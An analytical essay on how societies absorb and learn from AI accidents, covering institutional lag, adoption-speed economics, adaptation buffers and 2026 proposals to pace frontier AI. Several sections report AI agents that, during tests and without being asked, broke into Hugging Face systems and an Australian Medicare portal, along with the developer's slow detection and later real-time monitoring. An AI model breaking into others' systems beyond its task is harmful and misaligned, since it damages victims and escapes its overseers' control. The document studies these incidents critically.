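This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured either rate for a real society. But it shows that a society could recover almost fully from an accident that happens every four years, yet have almost no capacity to respond if the same accident happened twice a year. If accidents came less than about five and a half months apart, the gap would eventually pass 1 and the society would have no capacity left. The first few accidents would make the problem look milder than it is, because the gap takes time to build up. With accidents every six months, it is only 0.57 after the fourth.

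The formula assumes that a weakened society recovers as quickly as a strong one. But the people who would train new investigators and repair damaged systems are part of the capacity that accidents use up. If the rate of recovery is instead proportional to the remaining capacity, the result hardly changes for accidents four years apart, and the gap settles at 0.24. When accidents come a year apart, the gap keeps growing until the tenth accident uses up the last of the society's capacity.

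Learning has the opposite effect. If reforms after each accident make the next one a fifth less damaging, then with yearly accidents and the original rate of recovery, the gap peaks at 0.30 after the third accident and then shrinks. A society that has one accident a year could end up helpless if accidents mainly exhaust it, or nearly at full strength if they mainly prompt it to reform.

### Two breaches in the summer of 2026

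The attack on Hugging Face was one of two widely reported cases in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers. In the other, an agent researching Australian medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Nobody had told the agents to break in. The dates for Hugging Face come from a technical report by OpenAI. The dates for Medicare are in Australian time and come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

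| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI noticed | 19 July | by 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | September |

Hugging Face found and stopped the attack itself. It told the public on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had therefore finished dealing with the attack before OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, noticed anything suspicious.

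The Medicare breach took much longer to come to light. OpenAI's security team found it after 54 days, in a review of billions of past test and training runs, and took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email sat unread for about 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived, 92 days after the breach itself.

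OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, so the delay probably did little harm, but another delay of that length could do a great deal. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between someone finding a software weakness and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. This is a politician's round figure, but even if the true figure were a day, an inbox that staff check daily would be too slow.

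The Medicare breach came 22 days before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed the breach at once, it would have had three weeks to strengthen its other tests. That might not have prevented the attack, since the two cases involved different tasks. But Axios reports that OpenAI saw other warning signs weeks before the attack.

OpenAI seems to have become faster at warning those affected since then. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon said that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests, and that this let it warn the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours (Infobae, 2026, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*).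 That is much faster than the 83 days Services Australia waited for its warning, but the evidence for the improvement is one case that the company itself described.

The company also paused some of its training and testing. In November it said it now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use in which a model has access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company has signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR, and promised them "deep access" to its models and systems.

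Governments have moved more slowly. On 10 November, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all the recommendations of an official review and promised a regulator that could impose large penalties. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce the law in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review recommends that officials consider time limits for reporting, but creates no duty to report and sets no start date. Five months after the Medicare breach, an AI company whose agent broke into an Australian website could still decide whether to tell anyone. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have told the parliament that they would welcome a law on reporting.

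Neither case tested whether a society could recover from a severe accident, because neither destroyed much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the failure that starts a disaster from its spread, the failure to intervene and the failure to recover, and argues that evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The events of 2026 are good evidence that AI agents can cause accidents their developers did not expect, and that developers can take weeks to notice, but they are not evidence that a society would fail to recover.

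### When the reaction does the damage

In February 1933, the day after a fire gutted the German parliament's chamber, the government suspended civil liberties by an emergency decree that stayed in force until 1945. A serious AI accident could give a government a similar pretext. If that government already had automated police and surveillance, it would need fewer people's cooperation to keep its new powers.

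Secrecy does less visible harm by stopping people from learning from accidents. In 1975 a reactor near Leningrad, of the same type as those at Chernobyl, suffered a partial meltdown. The Chernobyl operators never learned what had caused it, and in 1986 one of their reactors exploded. Barak makes a similar argument about AI in his essay on Windows on Theory, saying that models only governments and AI companies can use have more opportunity to fail silently than models that millions of people use and independent researchers examine.

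OpenAI let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack, but asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Medicare breach fell outside those dates. Exame adds that the records were incomplete, and so large that the investigators used AI agents to help read them.

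Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing the details of a weakness before anyone has fixed it would help attackers. But secrecy with no end date is dangerous. A company can instead tell the affected organisation and a regulator at once, then publish the details a few weeks later.

Frightened governments may also ban something useful. Japan shut down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and burned more imported fuel instead. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, and that the additional deaths from cold outnumbered those from the accident.

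Hugging Face stopped the July attack with the help of an open model from China, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. After the attack, a government might have wanted to ban open models because people can run them without the developer's supervision, but a ban could have taken that defence away from the next victim. Attackers can use open models too, so one case does not settle whether to restrict them. It suggests that officials should find out who relies on a technology for defence before they ban it.

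### What would make harms compound

Barak guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, the cause will probably be a "hot mess", his term for a combination of problems that would not be catastrophic individually. He compares this to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict that no country had intended. Minor AI accidents could frighten people while job losses and disinformation reduce their trust in institutions and in each other. Nuclear powers might fear that AI will soon make their weapons useless, which would give them a reason to use those weapons before that happens. Policy could swing so wildly that public anger keeps AI out of hospitals and self-driving cars while armies rush it into autonomous weapons.

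Almost any bad outcome would fit this idea, which is its weakness. Barak admits that a hot mess is unpredictable by nature. His account is more useful for spotting dangerous combinations than for estimating how likely they are.

Bales offers a more exact version, a polycrisis model in which AI causes several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and lower wages. These harms interact, so together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, enough to cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He makes the fairly undramatic assumptions that no country or company dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow with the help of AI tools, and that no AI system has limitless ambitions.

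He aims only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, much as NASA studies how a mission might fail. He deliberately leaves out ways AI could reduce the same harms, for example by strengthening cyber defence. So the model is not a forecast, and most disagreement about it will probably be over the claim that harms will interact so strongly.

Two harms that happen at the same time can be independent, or one can make the other worse. Suppose a cyberattack on banks would cost a country £10 billion and a disinformation campaign would cost it £5 billion. If they are independent, the total is £15 billion. But if the campaign persuades people that the banks' genuine warnings are fake, customers will not secure their accounts, and the attack alone might cost £25 billion.

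Harms also compound when responding to them requires the same people. If a country has 100 specialists who can investigate an AI incident, and each serious incident occupies 40 of them for six months, it can handle two at once but not three. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) goes further, arguing that every crisis uses up emergency funds, investigators and analysts, and that governments then move the people who work on prevention to emergency response. In this account, those who wanted to do long-term work leave because of the constant interruptions, while officials delegate more to AI, lose more of their own ability, and eventually lack the resources to rebuild it.

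The evidence for this is weak. Sahoo's main equation for human capacity $C$ in an institution that never uses it is

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha)$$

where $D$ is the share of decisions that AI makes, $\delta$ is the loss from delegating them and $\alpha$ is the loss from disuse. With the paper's values of 0.08 and 0.09, and AI making every decision, capacity falls by 17% a year and halves in under four years. But even for an institution that uses its capacity, the equation contains nothing that could make $C$ rise. The finding that capacity keeps falling under every set of values tested is therefore mostly an assumption.

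Sahoo also reports that American federal spending on prevention fell 39% after inflation, from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and did not recover after the financial crisis. This result depends on how Sahoo sorted the budget into prevention and emergency spending. Sahoo also describes the drop as a fall from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which cannot be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007 and $150 billion was about a twentieth of that. Protected budgets for prevention, one of Sahoo's remedies, could still be a sensible precaution.

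Harms are more likely to fade when outsiders can help. Fire services can lend each other crews because large fires rarely break out everywhere at once. An accident that hit many countries together, perhaps because they all relied on one AI model, would leave few able to help the others. Countries can prepare by reserving some investigators, equipment and money for emergencies.

### What it takes to learn from an accident

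Small accidents can also make a society safer. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered the possibility that weaker AI systems will misbehave while the stakes are low, so that people can study what went wrong and correct it before stronger systems arrive. He took this reason for hope seriously, but warned that people may recognise a problem without solving it, and that a remedy for weak systems may fail on strong ones.

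The aviation industry learned in this way. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines' pilots. The United States then set up a confidential system, run by NASA since 1976, through which crews of any airline can report mistakes.

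A society can learn very little from an accident that nobody notices. The attack on Hugging Face was hard to miss and prompted others to look. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also broken into real systems during tests, Axios reports. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records and found no intrusions like OpenAI's into Australian sites, according to Infobae.

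People also have to work out who or what was responsible. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to blaming "rogue" agents for the July attack. An investigation that studies only how the model behaved may miss the decisions of the managers who built the test and chose its safeguards, and so help the company defend itself. The warning is fair, but investigators also need to understand the model's behaviour, just as those at Three Mile Island needed to examine both the valve and the managers.

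A society can learn from an accident only if it survives it. An air crash kills at most a few hundred people, so airlines could learn from hundreds of crashes over several decades. If the first serious accident with a more powerful AI system were large enough, few people might be left who were able to learn from it.

Finally, changes made after an accident have to work on the next system too. An airliner may fly for 30 years, so a lesson from its first year stays useful for a long time, but AI companies replace their best models within months. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured evidence of safety before major training runs continue, but acknowledges that it is hard to make this evidence as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Lessons about organisations, such as keeping full records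 and telling victims promptly, will probably last longer than lessons about a particular model.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to set basic safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn from experience. For that to work, companies have to report their mistakes, and they may be reluctant if the reports will be used against them. California is already suing OpenAI over what the state's attorney general says were 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. A company that expects such a lawsuit has a reason to keep fewer records. Australia plans to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. American aviation has long had a similar policy. Pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes usually escape a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

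## How the pace of development decides whether correction comes in time

Australia plans to introduce its law on reporting AI breaches in 2027, at least six months after the Medicare breach that prompted it. That is quick for legislation, but it may be too slow if AI agents change a lot in the meantime. Even a society that keeps every means of correcting its mistakes can act too late if the mistakes come faster than before.

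### How far behind institutions fall

Suppose AI agents in a country do a growing amount of work, $Q$, and its inspectors, courts and insurers can properly oversee an amount $A$. The work grows at a rate $g$, and the institutions close the gap at a rate $w$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = w(Q-A)$$

In the long run the institutions keep up with a constant share $s$ of the work. If $A = sQ$, then $A$ also grows at the rate $g$, so $gs = w(1-s)$ and

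$$s = \frac{w}{w+g}$$

| Time for the work to double | Time for institutions to close half the gap | Share they keep up with |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 50% |
| 4 months | 12 months | 25% |
| 12 months | 36 months | 25% |

If institutions take three times as long to respond, the harm is the same as if the technology grew three times faster. A country could therefore fall behind even while AI progress stayed steady, for example because experienced investigators resigned after a run of accidents or caseworkers forgot how to do the job they now supervise.

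Measuring institutions' lag in months can hide how much work they miss. When the work doubles every year, institutions that can close half the gap between their capacity and the work in a year can handle the amount that existed 12 months ago, so they miss half of the current work. When the work doubles every four months, the same institutions can handle the amount from eight months ago, but they miss three quarters of the current work.

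All this is illustrative, because AI capability has no agreed scale. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better training methods, later refinements and more computing power are together equivalent to increasing computing power more than 30-fold each year. On that measure, institutions that close half the gap in a year would keep up with only about 17% of the current level. But on the research institute Epoch AI's index of what the best models can do, the top score was rising by a steady 14 points a year as of September 2026. On that scale, the same institutions would always be about 20 points behind. The formula is most reliable for things people can count, such as appeals waiting for a court.

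*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also notes that faster technology has the same effect as slowing down everything that does not speed up with it. If the technology of the past century had arrived in ten years, the effect on decisions would have been like everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

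Some delays come from rules that exist for good reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' public notice of its advisory meetings, which may be one reason the meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the main trial results. The notice gives outsiders time to prepare objections. Removing it would speed up the decision but make it harder to contest.

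### A law and a technology over the same years

Legal scholars call the difficulty of regulating fast-moving technology the "pacing problem" (Winter and Bullock, *Radical Optionality*). The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, is an example. Its most demanding duties cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and most of those duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the high-risk duties, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal.

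METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released almost two years after the Commission's proposal. In May 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The horizon had therefore grown at least 270-fold in about three years, doubling roughly every four and a half months. If it doubled every four months, it would grow another 16-fold during the 16 months by which the EU postponed most of its high-risk rules.

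That projection is very uncertain. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks that long. It also revised its calculations in March 2026, which lowered recent models' results by up to 20%, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable. The tasks are mostly in software, and the figures describe tasks that models complete only half the time, which is not reliable enough for settings such as hospitals.

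A law also doesn't have to change each time AI improves. A duty to keep records of an AI system's decisions is as useful for a powerful system as for a weak one. Parts of the AI Act took effect sooner. Its bans on some uses, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour, began to apply in February 2025, and duties for the makers of general-purpose models followed in August. Lawmakers had added those duties during the negotiations, after ChatGPT became popular.

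Governments act fastest when they use powers they already have. Three days after Fable 5's release, the United States ordered Anthropic to restrict it. But an order to stop is much easier to write than a rule that thousands of hospitals and employers must follow for years.

### What waiting is worth

People who move too slowly also lose something, so they need a way to compare what they would lose by waiting with what they might learn. Suppose a new AI system has a 70% chance of causing a gain of 10 and a 30% chance of causing a loss of 20.

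| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$ |
| Pay 2 to wait and learn which it is | $0.7 \times 10 - 2 = 5$ |
| Deploy now, and undo it for a total loss of 3 if it is harmful | $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 3 = 6.1$ |
| Pay 2 to wait and learn nothing | $1 - 2 = -1$ |

Deploying at once with no way back has a positive expected value, but it is still a bad choice if waiting would reveal the answer. The difference of 4 is the value of keeping the choice open, after subtracting the losses from delay.

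The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this in 1974, in work on the environment. They used the term "quasi-option value" for the value of being able to act differently once more is known. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) summarizes their work and the later theory of Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, which treats an irreversible commitment like the use of a financial option. Someone who uses the option gives up the chance to use it later, so a small expected profit is not enough reason to commit. The mistake of committing too readily comes from leaving waiting off the list of choices. Li presents it as a failing of expected-value reasoning, but every figure in the table is an expected value.

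Waiting for a study can be better than deploying at once, even if the study might miss a problem. If people will deploy the system unless the study finds a problem, waiting is better as long as the study would catch a harmful system more than one time in three. But waiting is a mistake if people are already confident enough that the system will succeed. With a 95% chance of success, deploying now is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 7.5, even if waiting would give a certain answer.

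The best choice in the table is to deploy a system that people can easily withdraw, but this choice becomes less attractive as they come to depend on the system. If the total loss from undoing the deployment rises above about 6.7, waiting becomes better. A trial that starts as the way to learn with the least loss can therefore become a commitment. Something similar happened at the benefits office as it lost its caseworkers.

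### How fast to adopt when the harms are unknown

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about how fast a society should adopt AI, largely because they make different assumptions about how people find out what harm it does.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some industries that switched cannot switch back. People learn about the danger only as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, regardless of how many industries use the technology.

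In the main example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to appear on average. Half the industries using the technology when it appears would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times what they produced. After 20 years without trouble, the estimated chance of a disaster falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years under the best policy, but if it improves by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60.

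Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. First, they assume that a more powerful technology would do more damage in a disaster. Second, when the technology will bring enormous benefits for centuries, a few more years of delay matter little by comparison. Solving their equation with the same numbers also shows that the safest industries should switch after about nine years if the technology improves by 3.8%, and after 18 if it improves by 2.6%. So when progress is faster, the safest uses should start sooner and the most dangerous ones later.

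These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The model assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so switching brings little gain in the early years. That assumption does not fit a programmer who finds an AI assistant useful on the first day. If the damage is smaller than what the industry produces with the technology, the paradox disappears and faster progress should lead to faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their results. A more reliable conclusion is that companies will adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the harm. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy.

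Joshua Gans changes the assumption about learning. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), people discover harm by using AI, and they discover it sooner if they use it more. His model has two periods. Full use brings a benefit $b$ in each, and if AI is harmful, it also does damage $d$. If people can stop using AI, then adopting it fully in the first period is worth

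$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b$$

where $\mu$ is the chance that AI is harmful and $\delta$ is how much people value the second period relative to the first. The last term is the benefit they get later if AI proves safe.

With $b = 1$, $d = 3$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the model gives these levels of use in the first period. In the last column, people learn in a laboratory, which detects a harmful technology half the time.

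| Chance AI is harmful | No learning | Learn by use, can stop | Learn by use, cannot stop | Learn by waiting, cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% |

At a 35% chance of harm, people who could learn nothing would not adopt AI. If they can learn by using it and are able to stop later, they should adopt it everywhere at once, even though they expect a slight loss in the first period. If they can learn by using it but cannot stop, they should adopt a moderate amount, whether they began as mild optimists or mild pessimists. If they can learn just by waiting but could not reverse adoption later, they should not adopt yet, which is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's advice.

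Both kinds of learning exist, and they suit different harms. Gans notes that a laboratory can reveal a product's direct effects but not how millions of people will change their behaviour. For example, nobody could have worked out in a laboratory how teenagers would do their homework once they all had chatbots. But learning by use is a terrible way to find out whether an AI system helps people make a biological weapon. The formal model supports this distinction. If the damage is 100 instead of 3, full adoption makes sense only when the chance of harm is below about 2%, even if people can stop afterwards.

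People can sometimes learn from a system's use before its full release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. For example, a school district could try a tutoring system in ten schools for a year. Such a trial can reveal effects that appear in ten schools, but not those that appear only when every school uses the same system.

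*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. A company decides how far to scale up a technology that nobody can scale back down, and the company either bears too little of the harm or takes too much of the gain. The regulator may know less than the company about the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best worst-case result comes from capping how far the company can scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. For example, a regulator might allow a million users this year and five million next year if nothing goes wrong.

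The cap works in the model because it always lets the company go slower. A company that stays below the limit has usually seen something worrying, and the public would want it to slow down too, since the public cares more about harm than the company does. The cap is also the only policy of this kind that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. But the proof does not establish how high a real cap should be, and it assumes that the regulator can observe how far the technology has spread and enforce the limit, which would be hard with AI models that anyone can download.

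### Whether slow adoption leaves enough time

The economic models concern how fast people should adopt AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that adoption will be slow. They distinguish progress in AI methods, which can be sudden, from the development of useful products and the spread of those products through the economy. People, firms and laws have to change before a technology has much effect, and this takes decades.

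For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, for example, electric power did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came only when they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also required different ways of hiring, training and managing workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. Developers needed more than two decades to improve self-driving cars because they could not gather data by putting unsafe ones on the roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In the tests, it had used information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They expect hospitals to be careful because of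 such failures. But hospitals were already using this system when its poor performance came to light, so caution had not delayed its adoption long enough for the problem to be found first.

Figures for 2024 supported their view. In August, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Newer evidence is more mixed.

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months on the same Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that rate, half a percentage point a month, it would take almost ten more years to reach 80%, though adoption of a technology often speeds up partway through. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their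 use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms seem to be adopting AI without reorganizing their work around it, much as early factories installed electric motors but kept their old floor plans.

Adoption has been far quicker inside AI companies than elsewhere. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. But it suggests that the people who build AI face the fewest obstacles to using it, so slow adoption by others may do little to slow the technology's development.

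Narayanan and Kapoor expect both the benefits and the risks of AI to come mainly from its deployment. The attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence against relying on that expectation, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, before any hospital or bank had decided whether to use them. Slow adoption gives people time to deal with harms that require widespread use, such as deskilling or dependence on one supplier, but it gives much less protection against harm that a single developer or criminal can cause.

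Slow adoption can even make harm from misuse worse, because defenders are slow to adopt AI too. A water company may need two years to approve and install an AI tool that finds weaknesses in its software, while a criminal who wants to exploit those weaknesses needs no approval. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the EU's AI Act as one of the limits holding back risky uses, but its high-risk duties do not yet apply.

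### The time before a dangerous ability spreads

Defenders get some warning. The first model with a dangerous ability usually belongs to a company that controls access to it, and others can only download a model with the same ability later. Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. During that time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare.

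Toner thinks the interval will always end because, although training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, matching any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. She says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good laptop gaming chip only a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until anyone with enough land had that much in the soil. Inspectors would then have to watch almost everybody. Real nuclear controls have been enforceable partly because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also argues.

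She therefore wants governments to use the interval to make attacks less harmful. Governments could help power and water companies repair their software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and build factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends the same general approach, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability that has spread to a given extent. Most of this work would also help against attacks and epidemics that don't involve AI.

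A buffer starts when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous ability, so governments can lengthen it by forecasting earlier as well as by delaying the ability's spread. Suppose experts foresee that AI will be able to break into water systems. The best closed model can do it six months later, and open models catch up a year after that, so the buffer is 18 months. If the water companies need 24 months to upgrade their systems, they will be exposed for six months. Forecasting the ability six months earlier would close the gap, and so would a six-month delay in releasing the first open model that has it.

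Faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare. If all AI developers, including those who make open models, worked three times as fast, the 18-month buffer would shrink to six months. The water companies would still need 24 months, so they would be exposed for 18 months instead of six. Better use of AI could speed up their work too, but they would still have to wait for pumps, permits and engineers.

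Open models were not far behind the best closed models in September 2026. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, said its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on a general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. The best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 later that month. This gap of about 12 points does not translate directly into months. The index also averages many abilities, so an open model could trail badly at writing reports while nearly matching the best closed model at finding weaknesses in software. Governments that want to know how long they have before open models catch up would need to measure the lag separately for each dangerous ability.

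A shorter lag also helps defenders who rely on open models, as Hugging Face did during the July attack.

Toner admits that her approach may fail if AI advances very quickly. Governments might face several new kinds of attack within a few years, along with economic upheaval and international crises, and she thinks the world's chances would then be poor. A sudden discovery could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer in which to adapt. She is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience of criminals with new tools but none of machines more capable than themselves.

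Governments can also waste the time they have. In 2025 Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help beginners make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. A new vaccine factory can take several years to plan and build, so a government that ordered one only after an open model had made the danger clear would be starting just as the buffer ended.

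## What slowing development would gain and what it would risk

Governments that need more time to prepare for a new AI ability could try to delay it. But "slowing AI" can mean several things. In his Windows on Theory essay, Barak lists six activities that a pause might cover: training bigger models, improving existing ones, all AI research, only the research that makes models more capable, wider deployment, and even running models that people already use.

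### What each kind of slowing would reach

Slowing the training of new models mainly helps with harms that new abilities would cause. If a benefits office has already replaced its caseworkers with an AI system, a year without new models would not bring them back, because the office would still be using that system.

| What slows down | Problems it could ease | Problems it would leave |
|---|---|---|
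| Training of more capable models | New dangerous abilities, laws that lag behind | Deskilling and shared mistakes from systems already in use |
| AI's work on its own successors | Progress too fast for people to follow, a sudden lead for one company | Dependence on suppliers, misuse of existing models |
| Public release | Misuse by customers, rapid dependence on a new model | Accidents during training and tests, exclusive access for insiders |
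| Use in hospitals, courts, armies and other critical services | Deskilling, dependence, loss of people who could refuse an order | Attacks by criminals, accidents inside AI companies |

If companies trained new models less often, assistants might repeat old opinions for longer, and people's values could fall slightly further behind their circumstances.

Holding back releases while research continues would widen the gap between what AI companies can do and what everyone else can. Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would limit misuse, but it would also give a few people exclusive access that could help them seize power.

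### What people asked for in 2026

In June 2026, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, as Quartz (2026) reported. Their main concern was full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. They said little about how a pause would work but pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

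In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this let people sign even if they thought it was too early to act. One count based on LinkedIn figures suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape its wording.

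Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence could easily wipe out humanity, found the letter too mild. thezvi quotes his complaint that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others at over 90%. He says officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed that much about its safety.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow down now in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He wanted AI companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He also wanted governments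 to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian countries, if they could verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to show how stronger ones might go wrong. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from current models.

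In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law to enforce some of this. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they started to train it or use it internally, and when they released it. Regulators could block models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he does not say what the levels should be.

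The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. If AI eventually cut the time needed to build a model to ten days, a company could build 36 models a year, each with the help of the one before. A 90-day wait would reduce that to fewer than four. If each model took four months to build, the same wait would only reduce the number from three a year to just under two. The wait would therefore slow development most when progress is fastest, which is when people most need time to examine what they have built.

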